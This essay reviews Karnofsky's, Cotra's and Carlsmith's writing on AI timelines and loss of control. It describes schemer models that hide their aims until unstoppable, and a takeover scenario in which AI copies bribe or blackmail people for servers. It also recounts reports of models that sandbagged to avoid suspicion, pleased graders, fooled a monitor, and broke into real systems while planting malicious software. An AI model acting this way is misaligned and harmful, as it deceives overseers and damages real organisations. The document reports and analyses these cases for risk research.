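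Karnofsky and Cotra both erred on the side of later dates. Karnofsky normally gave a 60–65% chance to something if he would be mildly surprised for it not to happen, but he lowered this to 50% for transformative AI by 2060. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* suspected that social pressure was the reason, but acknowledged that this is very hard to test. A later date may simply feel like the cautious choice, even though it is the less cautious one for a funder preparing for a danger.

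Cotra has continued to publish forecasts and check them. On 14 January 2026, she made predictions for the end of the year. Within about two months, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, that the ones about software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

### Experts in AI forecasting

In 2021 Karnofsky explained why experts weren't making the same claims. He said, much as he had in 2016, that there was no field of experts on when such AI would arrive. The reports behind his forecast drew on neuroscience, economics, history and computer science, and no job or degree covered all four subjects. He didn't want to leave forecasting to AI researchers alone, which he compared to asking solar-panel companies, or oil companies, to forecast climate change.

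He agreed with sceptics that the discussion was small, homogeneous and insular. He still thought people should act before a mature field existed, because the field might take decades to mature and AI might arrive sooner. He argued that if everyone ignored ideas that lacked an expert consensus, it was hard to see how any new idea would gain acceptance.

He also argued that spreading the hypothesis was the best way to find its flaws, because more people would attack it. This is doubtful because, although well-known claims attract critics, Garfinkel had noticed that people took the popularity of AI risk arguments as a sign that someone else had already checked them.

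Outside volunteers looked for faults in Karnofsky's post in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, which concluded that his probabilities were reasonable given the reports and that credible experts had reviewed all but two of those reports. That shows he summarised his sources fairly, but not that the sources were right, and expert review had missed the mistake about algorithms.

By 2026 a small field did exist. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task they can complete, and Epoch AI tracks computing power, algorithms and spending. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, plans to update its forecasts every quarter. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median estimate for the arrival of an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software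 engineers than stop using it.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, the group's members also compared their best-known scenario with what happened in its first year. They concluded that the scenario's rapid climb to superintelligence would now run from mid-2028 to mid-2030, slightly later than they had written.

This is a great improvement on 2021, when Cotra had to guess at numbers that others now publish regularly. But the field is still small, its members move between a few organisations (Cotra now works at METR), and they have no consensus like the one on climate change. Alexander found that most current forecasts fell between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gives four reasons why long timelines are still possible.

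### AI in late 2026

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how many hours the task would take a skilled person. It was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of these tasks involve software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) also found that AI does best where a computer can easily check the result.

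METR's time horizon of 27 hours describes the length of tasks a finished model can do, whereas Cotra used "horizon" to mean how long training takes to show whether a change helped. Still, the progress on METR's measure fits Karnofsky's point about essays, that a model might learn long tasks from short pieces. It also favours the reviewers who thought Cotra had assumed too much long-horizon training.

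The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. It tests AI systems on real, paid freelance projects, and evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as the professional's. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

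These systems took much less computation than most of Cotra's anchors require. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10^26 operations, and that most of the recent growth in model capabilities came from better algorithms.

The anchors, however, are in operations with 2020 methods. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for six years, 10^26 operations in 2026 would do the work of

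10^26 × 3^6 ≈ 7 × 10^28

in 2020. That is past the lifetime anchor, which Cotra thought was probably too low, but more than a thousand times short of the short-horizon one. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the same run would be worth 10^32, which is exactly the short-horizon anchor. Nobody can measure algorithms well enough to say which anchor AI has reached. The medium horizon, to which Cotra gave the most weight, is well beyond either figure.

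Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI is detailed enough to show how far AI still is from meeting it. AI has to fit only one of the definition's three descriptions.

AI is closest to the first, developing a world-changing technology without human scientists. It has solved famous problems in mathematics, and METR found that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks. If the technology were better AI, developing it might need few experiments outside a computer. But people still decide much of what to work on, and most other sciences need laboratories, so AI doesn't yet meet this description.

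The second, doing most 2016 jobs or more than half of all work by wages, is further off. The Remote Labor Index includes only work that someone can do from a computer, and the best system still falls short on more than half the projects. Many 2016 jobs were in fields, factories, shops and hospitals. The version based on wages is closer, because computer work tends to pay well.

Governments also use AI for weapons and surveillance, the examples in the third description, but nothing so far compares with the industrial revolution.

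### What one outcome can show

A forecast of "more than 10%" is hard to prove wrong. Suppose one person gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and another gave it 40%. If it arrives by then, the second person gave that outcome four times the probability, which is moderate evidence for their view. If it doesn't, the first person gave that outcome 90% and the second 60%, a ratio of only 1.5 to 1. Karnofsky also called 10% a minimum and said he could sympathise with 40% or 50%, so neither outcome would count heavily against him.

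The separate parts of a forecast are more useful than the whole, because people can check them much sooner. Cotra's figures for spending and prices held up fairly well, but her figure for algorithms was badly wrong. The error matters most for the near term, because her model gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving before 2030, which many forecasters now treat as a serious possibility.

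With more than nine years still to go, Karnofsky's estimate of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 looks too low. It was more defensible in 2021, when the largest language models could write fluent paragraphs but do little else. But he had given the same figure for the same date in 2016. By 2021, five of the 20 years had passed and he had seen GPT-3. Keeping the estimate at 10% implied that the new evidence only made up for the lost time, which gave that evidence too little weight.

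## How readers were told AI could go wrong, 2021 to 2023

How soon transformative AI will arrive is a separate question from whether it will do what people want. Karnofsky spent little time on the second question in his 2021 series and left most of it to a guest post by Cotra. He returned to it in 2022 with several posts on how people might lose control of AI. Joe Carlsmith, who had estimated the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy, wrote the funder's most careful version of the argument that this could happen.

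In the 2015 cause report, the typical danger was a goal that people had written down slightly wrong, as with the paperclip factory. In the newer account, developers reward behaviour that looks good to them, without writing down a goal, and hope the resulting system has aims they would approve of.

### The child and the company

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Cotra (2021) asked readers to imagine being an eight-year-old who inherits a company worth $1 trillion. The child has no trusted adult and must hire an adult to run the company, invest the money and decide things like when the child goes to the dentist. The child can't see CVs or call references, and must choose using only interviews and work trials that he or she devises. Because the child is so rich, people apply for all sorts of reasons.

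Some applicants are "saints", who really want to look after you. "Sycophants" will do whatever pleases you now, even if it ruins you later. "Schemers" want to take your company for themselves.

An eight-year-old choosing someone to run a company could ask the applicants to explain their plans, but can't tell a good five-year plan from one that just sounds good. The child could choose whoever makes the decisions most like their own, but then the company would be run as an eight-year-old would run it. Or the child could put each applicant in charge for a while and keep the one who makes them happiest. A schemer can pass all these tests by behaving well until the job is secure.

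Each part of the story stands for something in the training of an AI model:

| In the story | In training |
|---|---|
| The child | People training a model more capable than they are |
| The applicants | The many different models that training could produce |
| Interviews and work trials | Practice tasks, and the scores people give the results |
| No CVs or references | Nobody can read a model's aims from its parameters |
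| Hiring someone | Ending up with one model that scores well |
| Handing over the company | Letting the model make important decisions |

Cotra used made-up objects called "thneebs" to explain how training might produce a model with the wrong aim. All the thneebs in the training pictures are red and have the same shape. People will probably go by shape if they then have to choose between a red object of a different shape and an object of the same shape in a different colour, while neural networks usually go by colour. Both rules fit every training picture, so once training has found one, nothing pushes it towards the other. Similarly, training a model for a complicated job could give it an aim that merely happened to go with high scores.

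A sycophant's aim is approval. A model that earns approval for high investment returns might put its customers' money into Ponzi schemes, which appear to perform very well until they collapse. One that earns approval for developing vaccines quickly might work out a vaccine in advance and then secretly release the germs it protects against. People would sometimes find out and penalise the model, but this might only teach it to hide what it had done.

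A schemer develops in three steps. Suppose developers are training a model to design drugs. Early on, learning more physics and chemistry nearly always leads to better drugs, so the model comes to pursue that knowledge for its own sake. Later it learns enough about the world to work out that it is being trained and that its trainers want drugs. If the trainers discovered its real aim, they would change the model, and it could never run the giant particle-collider experiments it is after. It therefore hides that aim and designs excellent drugs until nobody can switch it off.

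Cotra compared the first step to human evolution. Friendship and success once helped people have more surviving children, and people still pursue them even when they don't want children.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The story shows clearly why good behaviour in a test might not be reassuring, but it is much less helpful for judging how common schemers are. The child should expect some crooks to apply because a trillion-dollar company attracts them, but nothing comparable attracts schemers to the set of models that training might find. Cotra reported that optimists expect training to find something close to a saint most easily, while pessimists expect a schemer. She wrote that most arguments on both sides depend heavily on intuitions that are hard to put into words.

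Job applicants also arrive with their characters already formed. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that AI developers, by contrast, are in effect raising the adults they hire, so they could look for signs of scheming while a model is still too weak to hide them. Developers can also test copies of a model in thousands of invented situations, which no employer can do with a person. Pessimists reply that there may be only a couple of years between the first models that truly scheme and models powerful enough to decide humanity's future.

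Another commenter noticed that the applicants didn't include a well-meaning adult from an alien culture who is slightly wrong about what is good for you. Some optimists reject all three of Cotra's types as too human, because they expect advanced models to work more like tools or to act out of habit, without long-term goals. Cotra leaned towards the pessimists but called her view fairly unstable, and she didn't say how likely a catastrophe was.

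### Carlsmith's six claims

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability of one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems that people have lost control of take power from humanity by 2070. The systems he had in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people.

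He divided the argument into six claims. Each claim's probability assumes that the earlier claims are true, and the last column shows the probabilities multiplied together.

| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
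| Some of those in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The argument depends most on the third claim. Carlsmith thought it would be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, but developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and fear of lawsuits and regulation to make companies careful. But a company might overestimate its control over a very profitable system, or use it despite the risk because its rivals would.

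Carlsmith gave the fifth claim only 40% because $1 trillion in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from the end of human control. He thought the world might well respond effectively after damage on that scale.

He didn't trust the total much. When he tried low and high guesses for each claim, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also thought he should add a percentage point or two for scenarios that didn't fit the six claims.

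In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI can't easily explain the whole increase, because being certain of the first claim would only have brought the total to 7.9%. He had probably also become more worried about some of the later claims. By late 2026, with companies competing to sell AI agents, the second claim looks close to certain as well. Treating the first two claims as certain and keeping his other figures gives 9.9%.

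These numbers filled a large gap, because the cause report and the 2016 posts never gave the probability of a catastrophe. Without it, readers couldn't tell which step they disagreed with.

Splitting an argument into steps can also distort the final estimate. People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so each extra step tends to lower the result. Six claims at 90% each, for example, multiply to 53%. To check for this problem, Carlsmith restated the argument in three claims and again got about 5%. He acknowledged that this was a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

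Critics have attacked the argument itself. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* responds to a similar argument, that AI systems will mostly end up with bad goals and then take control of the future. One objection is that AI might learn human values as reliably as image generators learn faces. Image generators learn from examples what faces are like, so they don't leave out the nose, even though a face without one would look terribly wrong. Another is that corporations also have goals that differ from the public's and can do far more than any individual, yet they haven't taken over the world.

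The comparison with faces is a good answer to the worry that AI will misunderstand what people value, but not to the worry about Cotra's schemer, which understands perfectly well and pursues something else. Corporations depend on employees who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign, and a workforce of AI copies might do none of these things. Still, the example of corporations shows that powerful organisations with somewhat bad goals can remain under some control for a long time, which is a reason to doubt Carlsmith's fifth claim.

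### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky took up that fifth claim in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes. He asked readers to suppose that AI systems all over the world were working together to overthrow humanity, leaving aside for the moment why they would. He thought they could succeed even if they were no more capable than people, because there could be so many of them. Bostrom had earlier imagined a superintelligence that could invent new weapons and manipulate anyone.

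He took his figures from Cotra's biological anchors. Suppose that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 operations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computers used for training could then provide

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

of work. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies running for a year. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could also earn money to pay for more copies.

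The estimate depends on training a model taking vastly more compute than running it. Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with under 10^26 operations. By Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run a copy, 10^26 operations would support only about 30,000 copies for a year. Companies could run more copies than this because they have many other chips for serving customers.

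People could still switch the computers off, so the AI systems would need somewhere safe to operate, which Karnofsky called an "AI headquarters". They might bribe or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or take over a company's servers and fake the work they were supposed to do. He expected some warning signs, but compared the situation to the start of a civil war, when people can quickly go from not fighting to fighting once they see a chance of winning.

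Many readers thought that AI systems belonging to different companies and governments would keep each other in check. Karnofsky replied that this wouldn't help if the systems were willing to cooperate against humans, because what mattered was the total strength of AI compared with that of humanity. That is true, but it assumes the systems would cooperate, which the objection denies. Although copies of one model may well share an aim, rival companies' models might not, and if half of them sided with people, the balance of power would be very different.

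### Training that rewards deception

In the Cold Takes post *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Karnofsky explained why AI might try to defeat humanity. He meant it mostly as a plain-language version of a longer technical piece that Cotra published in 2022.

He chose the word "aim" because "want" suggests human feelings. The chess computer Deep Blue aimed for checkmate in the sense that it picked moves that were likely to lead there. An AI assistant with a web browser could aim in the same sense to get someone a great TV at a great price. Deceiving the seller or exploiting a security flaw could help it do that, and it could do either without malice.

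Companies would presumably notice an assistant that did this and train it to stop, but Karnofsky worried that they could only penalise the deception they noticed. He imagined training an AI to answer questions by rewarding answers he judged to be good. Sometimes he would be wrong, perhaps about how women were treated before farming began. He would then mark the AI down for telling him the truth and reward it for telling him what he already believed.

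Suppose he is right about 95 questions out of 100. An AI that always tells the truth scores 95, while one that always gives the answer he will believe scores 100, so training favours the second. He could ask a panel to check some answers more carefully, but then he would be rewarding whatever convinced the panel.

One objection is that training might find truth-telling first and stop there, because it is a simpler rule. Karnofsky answered that truthfulness isn't so simple when a question involves values and judgement, and that a capable enough AI would learn a complicated rule if that rule scored better. The advantage depends on the judges, since an AI gains little by studying their weaknesses if they rarely make mistakes or make them unpredictably.

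To explain why an AI that misleads a judge might go on to try to overthrow humanity, Karnofsky argued that control of the world would help with almost any ambitious aim, and that training might favour ambitious aims. An AI that aimed only to double its computing power, for example, would work hard until it succeeded, then stop being useful and be replaced. After many rounds of this, the systems still in use would tend to have aims that are hard to satisfy. He admitted that he found this part of the argument less convincing than the rest.

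He concluded that disaster was more than 50% likely if developers built powerful enough AI with existing methods and took no specific precautions. Carlsmith's figure is much lower because he was estimating what would actually happen, allowing for precautions and for the possibility that nobody builds such AI by 2070. Readers who remember only that disaster is "likely by default" could easily mistake that for a forecast.

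Karnofsky's account also partly answers Garfinkel, who had argued that engineers can't build a useful robot without teaching it what people want. Anyone can see that a cleaning robot has failed when it rips open cushions, but an AI that has learned to please its judges fails only where they can't see it. Part of the 2015 picture remains. Cotra explained in the comments on her post that she thought of sycophants as the result of rewarding the wrong thing, which is still a kind of badly chosen goal. Schemers are the new addition, because developers could reward exactly the right behaviour and still get one.

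### Why a good test result might mislead

Karnofsky wished AI safety were more like car safety, where engineers crash a few test cars and fix what goes wrong. The Cold Takes post *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* uses four comparisons to explain why AI safety might not work that way.

The cyclist Lance Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times while officials caught and disqualified many of his rivals for doping. Investigators later found that he had led the most sophisticated doping programme in the sport's history. Similarly, if people catch an AI lying less often after they retrain it, it may have become more honest or just better at lying.

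AI might behave well only while people can shut it down, and nobody can safely test what it would do otherwise. King Lear learned what his two flattering daughters were like only after he had given them his kingdom. Volkswagen's diesel engines turned on their full emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and produced up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. An AI could behave differently under test only if it could recognise the test, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists the ability to tell training from real use as one of the preconditions of the danger.

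Karnofsky's third comparison was between studying the AI of 2022 and developing human medicine by experimenting only on mice, because that AI was mostly too weak to deceive its supervisors in the ways that worried him. He suggested training models to deceive while they were still too weak to do much harm. His last comparison was with first contact with aliens, because any method that had worked on weaker systems might fail on AI far more capable than people.

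These comparisons are easy to remember, but the first two could make a sceptic impossible to satisfy, because if bad results are evidence of danger and good results may be faked, no test of behaviour can be reassuring. Karnofsky avoided this problem by naming research that could help, such as work on reading what happens inside a model. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, published on Cold Takes, he returned to the eight-year-old, who might limit what the new employee can do or have the candidates check up on each other.

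### Models that please their grader

Researchers can now experiment on AI models as well as mice. In an experiment by Højmark and colleagues, a late version of OpenAI's o3 model broke its promises far more often when it had learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task.

The same study included choices that hardly matter, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader preferred single marks and the users preferred double ones, and another copy on documents that reversed the two. If the first copy uses single marks more often than the second, the model is following the grader at the users' expense. They taught the preferences through training because a model might recognise an instruction in its prompt as a test.

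They did this with three such choices and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and, as a control, European Union law. They trained 36 copies of each of four versions of o3 and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. Pairings that didn't involve the grader changed little, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to any authority in the documents.

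The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks in a way that taught them to cheat. Reversing the grader's preference between two ways of writing a list shifted the first model's choices by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The second model's choices shifted by 15 points, compared with 2.

This is good evidence for the sycophant half of Cotra's story. Training for high scores seems to have produced models that do whatever they have learned the scorer rewards, even against their developers' wishes. But the o3 result comes from a single training run without safety training, and most of the tasks were short and simple.

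The experiment can't show whether any of these models is a schemer, since a schemer would also please the grader to protect some other aim. An optimist could point out that the late version of o3 broke its promise only 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. This suggests rewarding honesty mostly produces it as long as the model expects someone to check, but the experiment didn't test what happens when the model expects nobody to check.

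The worry Karnofsky illustrated with Armstrong also has some direct support. Højmark and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a choice between a coding style the user preferred and one the grader preferred. In one example, the model treated the choice as a test and used the user's style. They also cite a case where an Anthropic model got unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was deceptive to avoid being caught, although it was only trying to do well on a task.

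### Models that broke into real systems

More serious cases became public in 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. It found a fourth in August, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. The models had to break into a machine and retrieve a piece of secret information. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because someone had set up the exercises wrongly. In each run, one model worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

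Claude Mythos 5 did the most worrying things. It set out to plant a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Registering there required an email address, which required a phone number, so it tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for one. When this failed, it found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all this was a simulation.

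Anthropic first accepted that reasoning and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It withdrew this explanation in September 2026 after a longer investigation. Its researchers reran the model from various points in the record and made it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies that saw the same evidence without the preceding context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had acted recklessly.

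The other models behaved somewhat differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, and downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model stopped once it realised its surroundings were real, but usually kept going when the researchers reran it.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no cooperation between copies and no goal beyond the exercise. The incidents therefore don't support the scenario in which AIs scheme and wait for their chance. They look more like the risk described in 2015, that a machine would pursue the goal people gave it intensely and with little regard for anything else. The search for money, a phone number and an email address is also a small example of instrumental convergence, and the episode resembles Karnofsky's example of the TV-buying assistant.

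The lack of concealment is weaker evidence about schemers in general. A competent schemer would avoid doing anything so easy to discover, and Anthropic's wider search started with signs of internet access, not hidden aims. Anthropic was also judging its own models, although it has given METR broad access for an independent investigation. The wrongly configured connection doesn't explain every case either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

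Karnofsky's claim that safety is hard to measure holds up best. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, because Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. The incidents were almost the reverse of the King Lear problem, Karnofsky's fear that AI would behave well in tests and badly in reality. Mythos 5 behaved badly in reality while writing that it was in a test. When Anthropic later ran one of its new monitoring systems on the record of the incidents, the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that nothing real was at stake. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that outside observers wouldn't see its answers, as one would expect if training had taught it to look good.

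In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This gives some support to the optimists who expected developers to fix problems as they came up. Anthropic was cautious about the result because the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

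Visible misbehaviour may also be the easier part of the problem. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is quite positive about current models, though its author is still very worried about future ones. It describes the easy case as one in which developers only have to train away easily detectable faults, such as reward hacking. A schemer of the kind Cotra described would show no such faults until it was too powerful to stop.

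## Advice to readers, and how other explainers used the framing

By the end of the 2021 series, Karnofsky had told readers that AI might soon transform the world and that people might lose control of it, but he was much less sure what readers should do.

### Vigilance instead of action

In *Call to Vigilance*, the last post of the series, Karnofsky asked readers to be vigilant. He found it difficult to close by telling them how to help, as writers on neglected problems usually do, because he often couldn't tell whether an action would help or do harm. He wanted readers to put themselves in a position to do something useful later, rather than rush to do something and then move on.

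Readers could learn more about AI, or about the areas of policy and national security that affect it, and move into more relevant jobs when they had the chance. They could also meet other interested people, and he thought the effective altruism community was the best place to do that. He also asked them to fill in a form about their skills, since he was often looking for a particular kind of person to take a job or give advice. In 2024 he added a note recommending a newer form at the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

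The advice was honest, given how uncertain he was, but it suited some readers much better than others. A student could choose a degree because of it, while a 50-year-old nurse could do little except fill in the form. It also directed newcomers to a community where many people already agreed with him, so they were more likely to meet supporters of his thesis than good critics.

By 2025 Karnofsky no longer thought useful work was so hard to find. He told Wiblin in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* that almost anyone's skills could now help. His examples include training AI to do alignment research and developing policies on relationships between people and AI. He also argued that for many people the best place to work was an AI company like Anthropic, which he had joined that year. His wife co-founded Anthropic, so he has a large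 financial stake in its success.

### Caution and competition

In 2021 Karnofsky hesitated largely because he saw two reasonable ways of thinking about the problem that often called for opposite actions. He described them in the Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?*

The "caution" view holds that the main danger is haste. Companies racing each other may build misaligned AI, and countries with very advanced technology may fight for control of the future. People who hold this view want to slow AI down and build trust between the great powers. Karnofsky suggested an AI version of the Pugwash conferences, which aim to reduce the risk of war.

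People who hold the "competition" view care most about who builds transformative AI first, because that country or company may get to make the most important decisions. They want to speed up whichever builder they trust most, such as a company with wise leaders or a country that isn't authoritarian.

A new AI company run by careful people may therefore be good news on the competition view and bad news on the caution view. But the two views sometimes agree. For example, a country might hurry now to gain a long lead over its rivals, then use that lead to take the time to make its AI safe.

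Karnofsky ranked misaligned AI as the worst outcome and a scramble between countries as the next worst. In the second-best outcome, countries would negotiate rules in advance, such as a limit on how many digital people each could create. In the best, the world would put off every irreversible step until people had decided together what future they wanted, a period Toby Ord calls the "Long Reflection". This ranking favours caution, since both of these better outcomes take time and cooperation.

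He still gave serious weight to both views, but he feared that people would overrate competition. He thought most people get more excited about helping the good side win than about preventing an accident that would hurt everyone, and that they tend to be too sure which side is good. Speeding up an AI company can also make them rich. They find it easy to fear a rival country, while misaligned AI reminds them of *The Terminator*.

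These are good reasons for people to be suspicious of their own motives, but they don't show that the competition view is wrong. If AI is easy to align, it matters a great deal who builds it first. Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Respondents' estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically reduce the value of the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%.

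### Actions that should help on either view

Karnofsky thought people could help in a few ways without choosing between caution and competition. They could do technical research on alignment or study strategic questions, such as how quickly AI would go from very limited to very capable. They could help governments become more thoughtful and humane. They could also build a community of people, especially inside AI companies and governments, who expected drastic change and took the caution view seriously. He had less hope for donations, because he thought even $1 trillion wouldn't solve the problem while so few people understood it.

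Some of these actions are less safe than he suggested. A firm believer in competition may not want more cautious people inside the company they are backing. One of his examples of technical research was training AI to summarise text using human feedback. The same method later made chatbots better behaved but also far more profitable, which brought more money into the race that worried him.

### What to tell other people

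In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Karnofsky published more practical advice. *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023) was written for anyone good at reaching an audience, from journalists and novelists to people who could only talk to their friends.

He began with a story about how this could go wrong. You want a friend to worry about AI, so you plan to explain that it could soon be extremely powerful and that building it carelessly could be dangerous. Your friend quickly grasps how powerful it could be but not why it is dangerous, and sets out to make sure the right people build it first.

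Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this happen in several significant cases, but that he shouldn't give examples. The founding of OpenAI is a plausible example, since worries about AI risk helped persuade Musk and others to start it, and ChatGPT then set off a commercial race. Karnofsky was especially worried about national security officials, who he expected would conclude that if AI is dangerous, their own country had better build it first.

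He therefore advised against spreading two messages by themselves. One was that powerful AI is important and may come soon, and the other was that AI is dangerous in some vague way. "Dangerous" suggests "powerful", so even a warning can encourage a race. People who don't understand the danger may also relax too early, when AI systems stop misbehaving in obvious ways. He preferred six other messages:

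| Message | What it might achieve |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI could harm the people who build it | Give rivals a reason to slow down and cooperate |
| AI might behave well only while people are watching | Stop people from trusting good test results too quickly |
| Developers should show that a powerful system is safe before they release it | Put the burden of proof on the developers |
| Alignment research is good for society | Encourage talented people to do it |
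| Companies and governments may have to act in unusual ways | Make it easier to put safety ahead of profit |
| The world isn't ready for this | Make people careful instead of excited |

In the Cold Takes post, Karnofsky wanted audiences to understand how an AI could develop dangerous aims, well enough to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument. He recommended simple comparisons and repeated conversations with people who already trusted you, and was wary of viral posts. His standard is very demanding for conversations between friends, because he himself needed several long posts to explain how AI might come to deceive people, and few friends will listen to an explanation that long.

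He cited Google's 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons as an example of how companies might commit to safety standards in advance. Google dropped that promise in February 2025, so the example now shows how easily a company can abandon a voluntary commitment.

### From fear of regulation to fear of a race

In 2016 Karnofsky feared that publicity about AI risk would lead to misleading press coverage, premature regulation and hostility from AI researchers. By 2023 his main fear about publicity was that it would speed up AI development. He wanted the public to press AI companies to demonstrate safety, and he hoped governments might eventually enforce safety standards.

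Karnofsky considered the objection that public warnings had already done more harm than good by attracting investment. He disagreed because he thought a world without them might have more time but almost nobody preparing. He may be right, but nobody can observe that world, and he had spent years giving the warnings himself.

His fear about researchers looks exaggerated in hindsight. In 2023 hundreds of prominent AI scientists and other public figures signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. But they signed after seven more years of research and the release of ChatGPT, so they might not have welcomed an alarm in 2016.

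The new fear made it awkward that he had spent several posts of his own series arguing that AI could be a huge deal, and soon. In a footnote to the 2023 post, he defended this by saying that people had to understand it before they could do useful work on the problem, and that he had wanted critics to find his mistakes.

He had also chosen a title about a century because he expected it to be less exciting to the people he worried about than to the readers he wanted. He raised misaligned AI before he discussed dates, and he accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them. These precautions affected how people came across the series, but he couldn't control what others left out when they shortened it.

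### Two retellings of the series

Some other explainers adapted Open Philanthropy's writing on AI risk, some recommended it, some took money from the organization, and some had similar ideas that they could have found elsewhere. Adaptations are the clearest evidence of influence, because anyone can compare them with the original.

80,000 Hours' *This could be the most important century* is a short summary for readers who may never have heard of Karnofsky. It covers his arguments that 2% growth can't last and that people live at an extraordinary point in the history of the galaxy. 80,000 Hours was more confident than Karnofsky. It told readers that there was "not really" any future that would make the present unremarkable, while he objected to predictions of such a future only when people were too certain of them.

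80,000 Hours also reused most of his list of helpful actions, and admitted that it wasn't yet sure what the thesis implied in practice. It left out the choice between caution and competition, and listed alignment research as a priority without explaining how AI might become misaligned. It did link to all 11 posts and to MacAskill's objections.

The fullest adaptation is a film by Rational Animations, a YouTube channel. Its script appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2022 as *The Most Important Century*. According to a note in the script, Matthew Barnett wrote most of it, Cotra contributed several paragraphs, and Karnofsky reviewed it and suggested changes.

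Barnett kept the Duplicator, Roodman's growth curve, the survey of AI researchers and biological anchors. He also added material of his own, including Adam Smith's 1763 prediction that it was almost impossible to abolish slavery everywhere. Smith made it only decades before Britain outlawed slavery, and Barnett used it to show how badly a clever person can misjudge the future by extending the past.

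Another is a pile of gold that illustrates accelerating growth. It has one piece at midnight, two at noon, four at 6 pm, eight at 9 pm and 16 at 10:30 pm. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the pile becomes infinite at the next midnight. Someone who arrives at 10:30 and sees that the last doubling took an hour and a half would expect only 32 pieces by then.

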